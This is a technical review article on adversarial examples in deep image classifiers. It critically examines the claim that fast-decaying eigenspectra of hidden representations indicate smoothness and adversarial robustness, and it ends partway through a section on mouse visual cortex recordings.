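# Smooth hidden representations and adversarial vulnerability in deep networks

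## Adversarial examples, hidden layers and the claim that smoothness protects

An adversarial example is an input, typically a photograph, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered randomly chosen photographs so slightly that a person can hardly tell the two versions apart, yet a leading image network of the time labelled the altered ones "ostrich". They found such changes for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied. More than a decade later, researchers have neither a complete fix nor an agreed explanation.

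One proposed explanation for adversarial vulnerability is that a deep network's hidden layers map inputs roughly, so that two nearly identical images can have very different representations. A network with a smoother map would then be harder to fool. Recordings from the visual cortex of mice gave this idea much of its appeal, and it has since led to several training methods. Researchers have used "smooth" to mean that the map is differentiable, that the variances of its outputs fall off quickly, that its outputs change little when the input changes, that its gradients change slowly, or that each class forms a compact cluster. A network can have some of these properties without the others.

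### A classifier and its hidden layers

An image classifier takes a vector $x$ of pixel values and returns one of a fixed set of labels. In the simplest deep network each layer multiplies the previous layer's activities by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry:

$$h_l = \phi(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

The vector $h_l$ at an inner layer $l$ is the hidden representation of $x$. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax turns the scores $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_c e^{z_c}$. The margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the runner-up's. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score.

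Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, typically the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct label $y$. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input $x$ to raise the same loss.

### Budgets and attacks

Most work measures how much an input has been altered by a norm of the perturbation $\delta$, the difference between the altered and the original input. The attacker may use any perturbation with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 the attacker can change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps in a standard image file. Budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours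 has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for pictures of that size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

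For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss at $x + \delta$ is roughly $L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. If each entry of $\delta$ may be at most $\varepsilon$ in size, this approximation increases most when every entry is $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, matching the sign of the corresponding gradient entry. This is exactly the worst perturbation for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. For a deep network it is a guess that is good only if the linear approximation holds across the whole step.

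Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings the point back inside the budget, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping every value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The attacker usually runs PGD from several random points inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This pattern was observed in the networks they examined, and it does not rule out an isolated point with much higher loss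 that gradients fail to find.

### Adversarial training

The same paper states what a defender wants as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Adversarial training solves this min-max problem approximately by generating new adversarial examples against the current weights at every step, now usually with PGD. Generating them adds a lot of computation to each step.

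Goodfellow and Szegedy's group had already trained a network on an equal mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, using the MNIST data set of handwritten digits. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with random noise of the same size, which barely helped. Error was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. But they trained and tested with the same one-step attack, and later work showed that a network can learn to resist that attack without becoming robust.

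### Gradient masking, and what a weak test misses

A network masks its gradients when they give an attack no useful direction towards the nearest adversarial example, even though adversarial examples still exist. A simple way to do this is to make the softmax so confident that the computed loss and its gradient round to zero, which leaves FGSM and PGD without a direction to step in.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set by the defences' designers. They sorted the causes into shattered gradients (a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step), stochastic gradients (randomness at test time) and gradients that vanish or explode in very long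 computations. An attacker can work around each of these. If a step is non-differentiable, for instance, the attacker runs the real network forwards and uses a differentiable approximation of that step only when computing the gradient. Adversarial training with PGD was the main defence in their sample that did not depend on obfuscated gradients.

The paper also gives warning signs:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one;
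- an attack without access to gradients beats one that has them;
- random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- success stops short of 100% however large the budget grows.

Gradient masking still occurs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence whose loss surface was so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. With the defence's randomness switched off, the surface became much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained. A rough surface can therefore make a network look robust by hindering the attack, so comparing a smooth and a rough network under one gradient attack mixes differences in robustness with differences in how well the attack works.

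Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper bound on robustness, because another attack may break inputs that this one did not. The bound can be very loose with FGSM alone, because it tries only one point inside the budget. Random noise gives an even looser bound, as a linear score shows. Suppose the score has $n$ inputs with weights of equal size $m$. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ per input that matches the sign of every weight shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The chosen perturbation is therefore stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and nearly 400 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Real networks behave similarly. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The digits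 were hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Chosen changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the decision boundary as far from a typical image in most random directions but very close in a few particular ones.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial robustness is usually measured on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models on it with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and lowers a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026 the top model classified 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. This model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer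 and colleagues, 2024), was adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. A network with ordinary training scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

Some defences on the leaderboard have also held up better than others. Mądry's group reported 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and their entry stands at 44.04% today. Near the bottom are several defences with a geometric motive: one that restricts the space of hidden representations (0.28%), one that regularizes the network's matrix of first derivatives (0.26%), one based on clustering (0.00%) and one that regularizes along the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set near which natural images lie (1.35%). These methods may have implemented the geometric idea badly, so their scores don't refute it, but they do show that a geometric motive doesn't by itself guarantee robustness.

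Even the top models' robustness figures depend on the attack used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a variant of the leading model with an added sparsifying step as the most robust, at 75.28%. The leaderboard now lists that variant at 73.10%, after an attack that replaced the sparsifying step with a differentiable approximation. Bunzel's main subject is how much clean accuracy robust models lose. For the CIFAR-10 models in this category, clean accuracy averages 7.59 points below that of a standard network with the same or a similar architecture.

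In a recent exception to the pattern, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reached 76.63% on CIFAR-10 without using adversarial examples in training. Their network of coupled oscillators starts each run from a random state, so they tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws, and they treat the leaderboard's figures as context, not as a like-for-like comparison. In the same tests, the network's architecture alone reached 64.98%, while their pretraining method gave a standard network almost no protection. They still describe adversarial training and methods that clean the input before classifying it as the dominant approaches.

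On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger photographs, the usual perturbation limit is halved to 4/255. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong robust models, the best of which had 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy. They generated images on which pairs of these models disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images generated to make a given model disagree with another, that model predicted individual people's choices at about chance, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them about 86% of the time. Robustness inside a small norm ball leaves much of the network's geometry undetermined.

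### Too rough or too linear?

The two earliest explanations of adversarial examples conflict. In the first, Szegedy's group described the input-output maps of deep networks as "fairly discontinuous". They suggested that adversarial examples might form a dense set of extremely low probability, like the rational numbers among the reals. An adversarial example would then lie near almost every test image, but random sampling would hardly ever find one. A network built from continuous layers is continuous, and the same paper gives finite bounds on how much each layer can stretch a perturbation, so "discontinuous" can't be literally correct and is better read as "very steep in places".

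A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Many tiny changes, each aligned with its weight, add up to a large change in a linear score when there are enough inputs. For example, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.25. They argued that deep networks use components chosen to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Along the FGSM direction they found broad, contiguous stretches of misclassified inputs, rather than the scattered pockets suggested by the earlier account. Linearity also helped explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks, which is hard to explain by extreme irregularity. When a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both erred on examples made for the deep one,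 they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

Both explanations are now mainly of historical interest, but the logistic regression remains a problem for the claim that smoothness protects. Its score is a linear function, which is infinitely differentiable and has no curvature, yet a tiny perturbation makes the classifier fail. Whatever protects a network must therefore involve how steep the map is, and in which directions.

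### The spectrum of a hidden representation

The recent form of the smoothness claim starts from a statistic that says nothing directly about steepness. Run a large set of images through a network, record the hidden representation $h$ of each at one layer, and compute the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the mean representation. Its eigenvalues, in descending order $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_N$, are the variances along the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the representations spread most, second most and so on. This list is the eigenspectrum. In many cases it roughly follows a power law, $\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$, and the spectral exponent $\alpha$ measures how fast it decays.

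The effective dimension puts the spread into one number:

$$D = \frac{\big(\sum_n \lambda_n\big)^2}{\sum_n \lambda_n^2}.$$

If 1,000 units have equal variance in every direction ($\alpha = 0$), $D$ is 1,000. It drops to about 34 at $\alpha = 1$ and to about 2.5 at $\alpha = 2$, where nearly all the variance lies in a few directions. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, instead count the components needed to pass 90% of the variance, which for the same 1,000 units would be about 470 at $\alpha = 1$ and 6 at $\alpha = 2$. Both measures give the same ordering, but their values can differ more than tenfold.

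### The argument in three steps

The case for smoothness as protection comes down to a chain of three claims:

1. A fast-decaying spectrum shows that a representation is smooth.
2. A smooth representation moves little when the input changes little.
3. A representation that moves little keeps its label.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) train hidden layers to form compact, well-separated classes. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, they state most of this chain explicitly, linking smoothness to fast spectral decay. They argue that without smoothness, nearby inputs evoke widely scattered responses, which are therefore fragile. The claim that came out of the cortex work is more guarded. As Nassar and colleagues report it, a spectrum near $1/n$ balances expressiveness against robustness, so faster decay is not necessarily better.

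Each step in the argument can fail independently. A spectrum describes how the representations of a whole data set are spread out, but not which input maps to which representation. The theorem behind the cortex work shows that smoothness implies spectral decay, but the argument needs the converse. A differentiable function can also be arbitrarily steep, as the logistic regression showed. Multiplying a layer's activities by ten leaves its spectral exponent and effective dimension unchanged but makes every perturbation move the representation ten times as far. If the next layer then divides by ten, no label changes, because whether a perturbation changes the label depends on how far it moves the representation relative to the margin.

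It is unclear whether the chain supports a causal claim or only a correlational one. If regular geometry produces robustness, imposing that geometry on a network should raise its robust accuracy. But the two could also occur together because one training method produces both, in which case copying the spectrum without the method would not improve robustness. Ren's group trained networks with their geometric objective and found that they resisted FGSM and random noise better than ordinarily trained networks and had a different spectrum. Both the resistance and the spectrum are outcomes of the same training, so the comparison cannot show that one caused the other. Nassar's group tested the causal claim more directly by using a training penalty to change the spectrum itself, though such a penalty may also change the scale of the activities, the margins or the usefulness of the gradients to an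 attacker. A convincing test would have to hold those fixed, or at least measure them, and use attacks strong enough to expose gradient masking.

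## What the spectrum of a representation says about its differentiability

The idea that a fast-decaying spectrum shows a smooth representation goes back to a theorem from a study of mouse visual cortex. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) found that the variance of the $n$th principal component of the cortex's responses to natural images fell off roughly as $1/n$. They proved that with a slower decay the population code could not be smooth. Several papers on artificial networks have used the converse to infer smoothness from the spectrum, often on layers that don't meet the theorem's conditions.

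### The theorem

Suppose that $d$ parameters fix each stimulus. For a line that can only rotate, $d = 1$. For a set of photographs, $d$ is the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels. A population of $N$ neurons, or a hidden layer of $N$ units, responds to stimulus $s$ with a vector $f(s)$, whose eigenspectrum over the whole stimulus set is $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, as Nassar and colleagues restate the result,

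$$f \text{ differentiable} \;\Longrightarrow\; \lambda_n \text{ decays faster than } n^{-(1+2/d)}.$$

The critical exponent $1 + 2/d$ is 3 for one parameter, 2 for two and 1.25 for eight, and it approaches 1 as $d$ grows.

Continuity has a lower threshold than differentiability, requiring an exponent above 1. The total variance of the responses is the sum of the $\lambda_n$, which is infinite if $\lambda_n = n^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha \le 1$. But a continuous map on a closed and bounded set of stimuli has bounded responses, so its variance must be finite.

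Here, "differentiable" means that the average squared slope of $f$ is finite. A map with kinks can satisfy this, such as a layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0, z)$ and have a kink at zero. The slope measures only the effect of changes that turn one possible stimulus into another, so the theorem does not cover any other change to the pixels.

### Deriving the threshold for a circular stimulus

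The threshold is easiest to derive for a stimulus that is an angle $\theta$. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, work with a code whose components are sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency:

$$r_{2n-1}(\theta) = n^{-\alpha/2}\cos n\theta, \qquad r_{2n}(\theta) = n^{-\alpha/2}\sin n\theta.$$

Each real neuron can respond with its own mixture of these waves, because rotating the axes doesn't change the variances or any distances. The two components at frequency $n$ each have variance $n^{-\alpha}/2$, so the spectrum is a power law with exponent $\alpha$.

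Differentiating a wave of frequency $n$ multiplies its amplitude by $n$ and its squared amplitude by $n^2$. The squared length of the derivative is therefore

$$\left\|\frac{dr}{d\theta}\right\|^2 = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n^2\, n^{-\alpha} = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n^{2-\alpha},$$

which is finite only if $\alpha > 3$. This is $1 + 2/d$ with $d = 1$. A spectrum can have a finite total variance and still give an infinite slope, because the slope puts much more weight on the high frequencies.

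The distance between the responses to two nearby angles shows what happens on each side of the threshold. For angles that differ by $\delta$,

$$\|r(\theta+\delta) - r(\theta)\|^2 = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{2(1-\cos n\delta)}{n^{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 2$ the sum is exactly $\pi\delta - \delta^2/2$ for $\delta$ between 0 and $2\pi$. Turning the stimulus by one degree then moves the response by 0.23, about a tenth of the largest distance between any two responses. Turning it by a hundredth of a degree moves the response by 0.023. Because the response change shrinks only tenfold when the angle shrinks a hundredfold, the ratio of response change to stimulus change grows without limit as the angle approaches zero. At $\alpha = 4$ the same two turns move the response by 0.022 and 0.00022, and the ratio approaches about 1.28 per radian.

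### More dimensions, and codes that are not sine waves

With $d$ parameters the waves have a frequency in each direction, and the number of waves with total frequency up to $K$ grows as $K^d$, the volume of a ball. Ordered from slow to fast, the $n$th wave therefore has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$, and differentiation multiplies its variance by about $n^{2/d}$. The squared slope becomes

$$\sum_{n} n^{2/d}\, n^{-\alpha},$$

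which is finite only if $\alpha > 1 + 2/d$. High-dimensional stimuli have a lower threshold because so many different slow waves fit into a high-dimensional space. The variance can then spread over many components before any of them has to vary quickly.

The theorem also covers codes that aren't built from waves. Any response can be written as

$$f(s) = \mu + \sum_n \sqrt{\lambda_n}\,\psi_n(s)\,v_n,$$

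where $\mu$ is the mean response, $v_n$ is the direction of the $n$th principal component, and $\psi_n(s)$ is the position of stimulus $s$ along it, scaled to have variance 1. Because the directions are perpendicular, the average squared slope of $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Df\|^2 = \sum_n \lambda_n\, g_n, \qquad g_n = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \psi_n\|^2.$$

Here $g_n$ measures how fast the $n$th component varies from one stimulus to the next. The functions $\psi_n$ are uncorrelated, and only a limited number of uncorrelated functions can all vary slowly. For stimuli spread evenly over a bounded region, the sum of the first $n$ values of $g$ is at least the corresponding sum for the $n$ slowest waves. Since the $\lambda_n$ are in descending order, the squared slope is at least a constant times $\sum_n \lambda_n n^{2/d}$. If the slope is finite, this sum is also finite, and because the $\lambda_n$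 are descending, they must fall faster than $n^{-(1+2/d)}$.

The spectrum consists of the $\lambda_n$ alone. The argument needs only a lower limit on the $g_n$, and they have no upper limit.

### What a fractal code looks like

Below the critical exponent, the circular code is a fractal. At $\alpha = 2$ the response traces a closed curve of infinite length. Covering this curve with balls of radius $r$ takes about $1/r^2$ of them, as it would for a flat surface, rather than the roughly $1/r$ needed for an ordinary curve. If a neuron mixes the waves at random, its response plotted against the angle looks like a random walk that returns to its starting point, with no straight stretch at any magnification. Tatsukawa and Teramae illustrate this by plotting the responses of single neurons and projecting the whole curve onto three random directions. Above the critical exponent, the same construction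 gives a smooth loop.

Stringer and colleagues warned that in a code that isn't smooth, small changes in the input could dominate the population's activity. This sounds like adversarial vulnerability. But Tatsukawa and Teramae calculated how accurately an ideal decoder could recover the angle from a noisy response, and found that fractal codes do no worse than smooth ones. They add noise of strength $\sigma_1$ to the stimulus and independent noise of strength $\sigma_0$ to each neuron. With $S = \sum_n n^{2-\alpha}$ for the squared slope, the smallest achievable error variance is, when the noise is weak,

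$$\sigma_1^2 + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{S}.$$

The more steeply the neurons' responses change with the stimulus, the less their own noise adds to the error. When $\alpha \le 3$, $S$ is infinite and only the noise already in the stimulus contributes. The error therefore reaches its minimum at $\alpha = 3$ and stays there as the code gets rougher.

A flatter spectrum adds variance at high frequencies and leaves the low frequencies nearly intact, so a decoder can rely on the low-frequency components. In Tatsukawa and Teramae's simulations, removing the highest-frequency components first barely affected the decoder's estimate until few components were left, while removing the lowest-frequency ones first quickly ruined it. They conclude that robustness alone doesn't explain why the cortex's exponent is near the critical value, and suggest that energy use also matters. Total activity grows as the exponent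 falls, so even a small penalty on activity makes the critical exponent the best choice.

These results assume random noise and a decoder designed for the code. An adversary instead chooses the perturbation, and a trained network's later layers may well rely on fast components. Whether a fractal code causes errors therefore depends on which components the next layer uses, not on the code alone.

### Why a steep spectrum does not show smoothness

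A fast-decaying spectrum does not imply a differentiable map, so the converse of the theorem is false. A single unit that outputs 0 for half of the stimuli and 1 for the other half, with a jump between them, is a counterexample. Its covariance matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, 1/4. No spectrum can decay faster, yet the map is discontinuous. In the formula for the slope, $\lambda_1$ is small but $g_1$ is infinite.

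A rough code can have exactly the same spectrum as a smooth one. If we take the smooth circular code with $\alpha = 4$, cut the circle of stimuli into a thousand equal arcs and shuffle them, each stimulus evokes the response that another stimulus evoked before. The new map has about a thousand jumps, but the set of responses is the same, and so are the covariance matrix, the spectral exponent and the effective dimension.

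The same construction at $\alpha = 2$ contradicts a stronger claim in the literature. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) correctly presents the theorem as a necessary condition, but describes a representation whose exponent lies between 1 and $1 + 2/d$ as "continuous (but not differentiable)". An exponent in that range permits continuity but doesn't guarantee it, since the shuffled code has such an exponent and isn't continuous.

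Stringer and colleagues state their result as a condition that rules out differentiability: if a population is infinite and its spectrum decays too slowly, its map can't be differentiable. Slow decay can therefore be evidence against smoothness, but fast decay doesn't prove that the map is smooth.

### Finite networks have finite slopes

Even the contrapositive is of no use for an actual network, which has finitely many units. With ReLU or tanh activations, a layer stretches a perturbation by no more than its weight matrix does, so the finite bounds that Szegedy's group gave for single layers multiply over $L$ layers:

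$$\|h_L(x) - h_L(x')\| \le \|W_L\| \cdots \|W_1\| \, \|x - x'\|,$$

where $\|W_l\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $W_l$ stretches any vector. With finite weights the right-hand side is finite, whatever exponent someone measures in the hidden layers. A tanh network is infinitely differentiable and a ReLU network has only kinks. Both facts follow from the activation function, and no measured spectrum can overturn them.

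The exponent can still give some information about how steep a finite code is. The table gives the slope of the circular code, divided by the size of its response, when the code stops after a given number of frequencies.

| Spectral exponent $\alpha$ | 1,000 frequencies | 1,000,000 frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 | 186,000 |
| 2 | 25 | 780 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

All eight codes are infinitely differentiable. When the exponent is below the threshold, the slope grows quickly as the code gains frequencies. Above the threshold, the slope hardly changes. The exponent therefore predicts how fast the slope grows as codes get larger. This prediction depends on the waves appearing in order of frequency, which is true in this model but not of spectra in general.

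Nassar and colleagues note that biological and artificial networks are finite, but answer that sufficiently wide networks still show effects of the infinite limit. This is a reasonable guide to what to test. But they also apply the theorem to a layer whose activities they have whitened (linearly transformed so that all components have equal variance), and write that "the manifold becomes non-differentiable". Whitening a finite layer multiplies its activities by a fixed, finite matrix, which may make the map much steeper in some directions but can't make a differentiable map non-differentiable.

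Researchers cannot apply the theorem directly to their measurements, for two further reasons. It concerns only the tail of the spectrum, so no change to the first thousand eigenvalues affects its conclusion. It also assumes infinitely many stimuli. An experiment with 3,000 images yields only 3,000 responses, and both an infinitely differentiable map and a discontinuous one can fit them exactly.

### Hidden layers inherit the spectrum of their inputs

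There is also a simpler explanation for why hidden layers have power-law spectra. The pixels of natural images already have one, and a layer may simply pass it on. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove this for one layer with random weights. Their inputs are Gaussian with $\lambda_j$ proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$ up to constant factors, for some $\alpha > 1$. They multiply the inputs by a random Gaussian matrix and apply a polynomial of degree $p$ to each of the $N$ results. With high probability, the eigenvalues of the layer's output are then of order

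$$\left(\frac{\log^{p-1}(j+1)}{j}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for all $j$ up to a constant times $N/\log^{p+1} N$. The remaining eigenvalues also follow $j^{-\alpha}$, up to larger logarithmic factors. The layer inherits the exponent exactly, and the activation function affects only the logarithmic correction.

The proof covers polynomials, which are infinitely differentiable. Paquette and colleagues also ran numerical tests with ReLU and with the Heaviside function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They used an input exponent of 1.31, layers of 1,000 to 10,000 units, and twice as many input dimensions as units. With both functions, the leading eigenvalues decayed with the same exponent as the inputs. Every Heaviside unit is discontinuous, so a layer of them is not differentiable. But the critical exponent for the largest layer, with 20,000 input dimensions, is 1.0001, so inferring smoothness from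 an exponent of 1.31 would wrongly class that layer as differentiable.

Only the leading eigenvalues match the power law. At finite width the tail lay above it, and it came down as the layers got wider. For the Heaviside function, the excess looked like a floor produced by the high-degree terms in the function's polynomial expansion. The function's jump may well show up in the tail, which is the part of the spectrum the theorem is about. But the tail is also the hardest part to estimate, and studies of networks often fit the exponent to other parts of the spectrum.

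It is also a mistake to infer from an exponent below 1 that a representation is discontinuous. Paquette and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images through networks and fitted the exponent to the 11th through 200th eigenvalues. The exponent was 1.35 for the images themselves, 0.95 after four random ReLU layers, and 0.33 in one intermediate layer of a trained 20-layer residual network, a common type of image classifier. Both network representations are continuous, despite having exponents below 1.

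The logarithmic correction can also cause small differences in a fitted exponent. For Gaussian inputs with $\alpha = 1.31$ and polynomial activations of degree two or three, the same fitting window gave exponents between 1.06 and 1.17, even in the limit of infinite width. Someone who uses 1 as the border between rough and smooth could easily mistake a shift of this size for a change in smoothness.

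Training changes the spectrum further. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) attributes the power law of a hidden layer to input structure and learning together, and notes that how such spectra form is still poorly understood. An exponent measured in a trained network therefore depends on at least the statistics of the images, the effect of training and the choice of fitting window, in addition to any effect of slope.

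### A discontinuous code with a cortical spectrum

The neurons in the original recordings communicate through all-or-nothing spikes. Bauer, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks*, studied large random networks whose units switch between two states. They calculated the network's kernel, a function that gives the similarity of its responses to two stimuli based on how similar the stimuli are. Identical stimuli produce identical responses, but the similarity drops by a fixed amount as soon as the stimuli differ at all, because one unit switching at a different moment is enough to send the whole network along another path. As the stimuli become more different, the similarity declines gradually.

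The resulting code is discontinuous at small scales but orderly at large ones, and it is useful for classification. With about 4,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a linear readout of such a network distinguished cars from planes with 80% accuracy, the same as a readout of a comparable feedforward layer. When Bauer and colleagues fed their model the natural images from the mouse experiment, its spectrum closely matched the recorded one. In their abstract they describe the codes of such networks as smooth and differentiable, but in their analysis they find the code "locally non-differentiable".

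Their calculation also shows why the jump does not appear in the spectrum. Different natural images are rarely nearly identical, so the kernel's behaviour for nearly identical stimuli has little effect on a covariance matrix computed from a few thousand of them. Bauer and colleagues found several kernels that differ only at similarities higher than that of any pair of images in the set, and all of them gave the same exponent. Adversarial examples lie very close to the original image, within the range of similarities that such a measurement leaves out.

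### How network papers have used the theorem

The clearest example of reading the theorem backward is in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2020). Jiang, Zhou and Huang state the theorem correctly, then write that with fast decay "the population coding occurs in a smooth and differentiable manifold", and conclude that the coding is robust "even under adversarial attacks". Neither step follows. They trained networks with 200 ReLU units per layer on handwritten digits and found exponents below 1 in the first layer and larger ones in deeper layers, which they took as a possible transition from non-smooth to smooth coding. But all of these layers have finite slopes and the same kind of kinks.

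Jiang and colleagues also fitted the exponent to the first ten principal components, because these held more than 95% of the variance and the spectrum dropped sharply after about the tenth. This is a reasonable way to describe where most of the variance lies, but the theorem concerns the tail of the spectrum. With ten digit classes, the first ten components probably reflect mainly how far apart the class means are. Paquette and colleagues started their fits at the 11th eigenvalue to avoid this effect.

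Later papers make similar inferences:

- Ren and colleagues write that their geometric training method "leads to smooth and differentiable manifolds". They also take the slower decay in the later part of an ordinarily trained network's spectrum as explaining its weak robustness.
- *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) describes the exponents in mouse and macaque visual cortex as "constraining the network to use a continuous and differential code of the input".
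- Morales and Muñoz (2021), in *Optimal Input Representation in Neural Systems at the Edge of Chaos*, call the bound a necessary condition, but then use it to sort the settings of a 2,000-unit tanh network into those with a continuous and differentiable representation and those without one. A tanh network of that size is differentiable at every setting.

Tatsukawa and Teramae also describe a code as smooth when its exponent is above the threshold. This is correct in their case because their components are waves ordered by frequency, and the converse, that an exponent above the threshold implies smoothness, holds for such codes.

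### What can be saved

The backward reading has a sound version, for infinitely wide random layers. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere and derive the eigenvalues from the kernel's behaviour where two inputs nearly coincide. Let $t$ be one minus the cosine of the angle between the inputs. If the first term in the kernel's expansion that isn't a whole power of $t$ is $t^{\nu}$, then on a sphere of dimension $d$ the eigenvalues at frequency $k$ fall as $k^{-(d+2\nu)}$. There are about $k^{d-1}$ components at each frequency, so the $n$th component overall has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$, and the spectral exponent is

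$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{2\nu}{d}.$$

For step units $\nu$ is 1/2 and for ReLUs it is 3/2, which gives exponents of $1 + 1/d$ and $1 + 3/d$. The critical value $1 + 2/d$ lies halfway between them and correctly separates these two cases, since an infinitely wide layer of step units has an infinite slope and an infinitely wide ReLU layer has a finite one. The effect of depth is also as expected. Bietti and Bach found that adding ReLU layers leaves the exponent unchanged, while each additional layer of step units halves $\nu$ and moves the exponent closer to 1. With an infinitely differentiable activation function the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $n$.

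The converse works in this setting because evenly spread inputs and random weights force the components to be waves on the sphere, with frequencies that rise in a known order. This fixes the $g_n$, which are otherwise free. A trained network of finite width on natural images meets none of these conditions. Even if it did, the two exponents would be too close to distinguish on photographs. They are 2 and 4 for $d = 1$, but 1.01 and 1.03 for $d = 100$, and a single random ReLU or tanh layer in the experiments of Paquette and colleagues could lower the fitted exponent by as much as 0.26.

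The exponent may still support a weaker, empirical claim about how steep a map is. Morales and Muñoz varied the strength of their network's internal connections and inputs, and measured at each setting whether small differences in the network's state grew or shrank over time. The settings with an exponent below 1 coincided almost perfectly with those where differences grew, which is the usual sign of chaos. The theorem can't explain this, since the network is differentiable throughout. But repeated amplification can make a differentiable map extremely steep, and the exponent seems to have tracked that steepness in this network. However, they measured sensitivity to the network's starting state, not to the image. Before using the exponent to gauge steepness in another network, one would have to compare it with slopes computed from that network's gradients.

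## Spectra measured in visual cortex and in trained networks

Researchers have measured eigenspectra in the visual cortex of mice, monkeys and people, and in networks trained with and without adversarial examples. The results partly support a common interpretation, which is that the cortex has a spectral exponent near 1 and is robust, ordinary networks have lower exponents and are fragile, and robust networks lie in between. But the studies that measured exponents in the cortex did not test the same neurons with adversarial attacks, and the exponents from different studies often describe different parts of the spectrum.

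### Recordings from mouse visual cortex

The exponent near 1 comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*. Stringer's group showed awake mice 2,800 photographs, each twice, and recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex.

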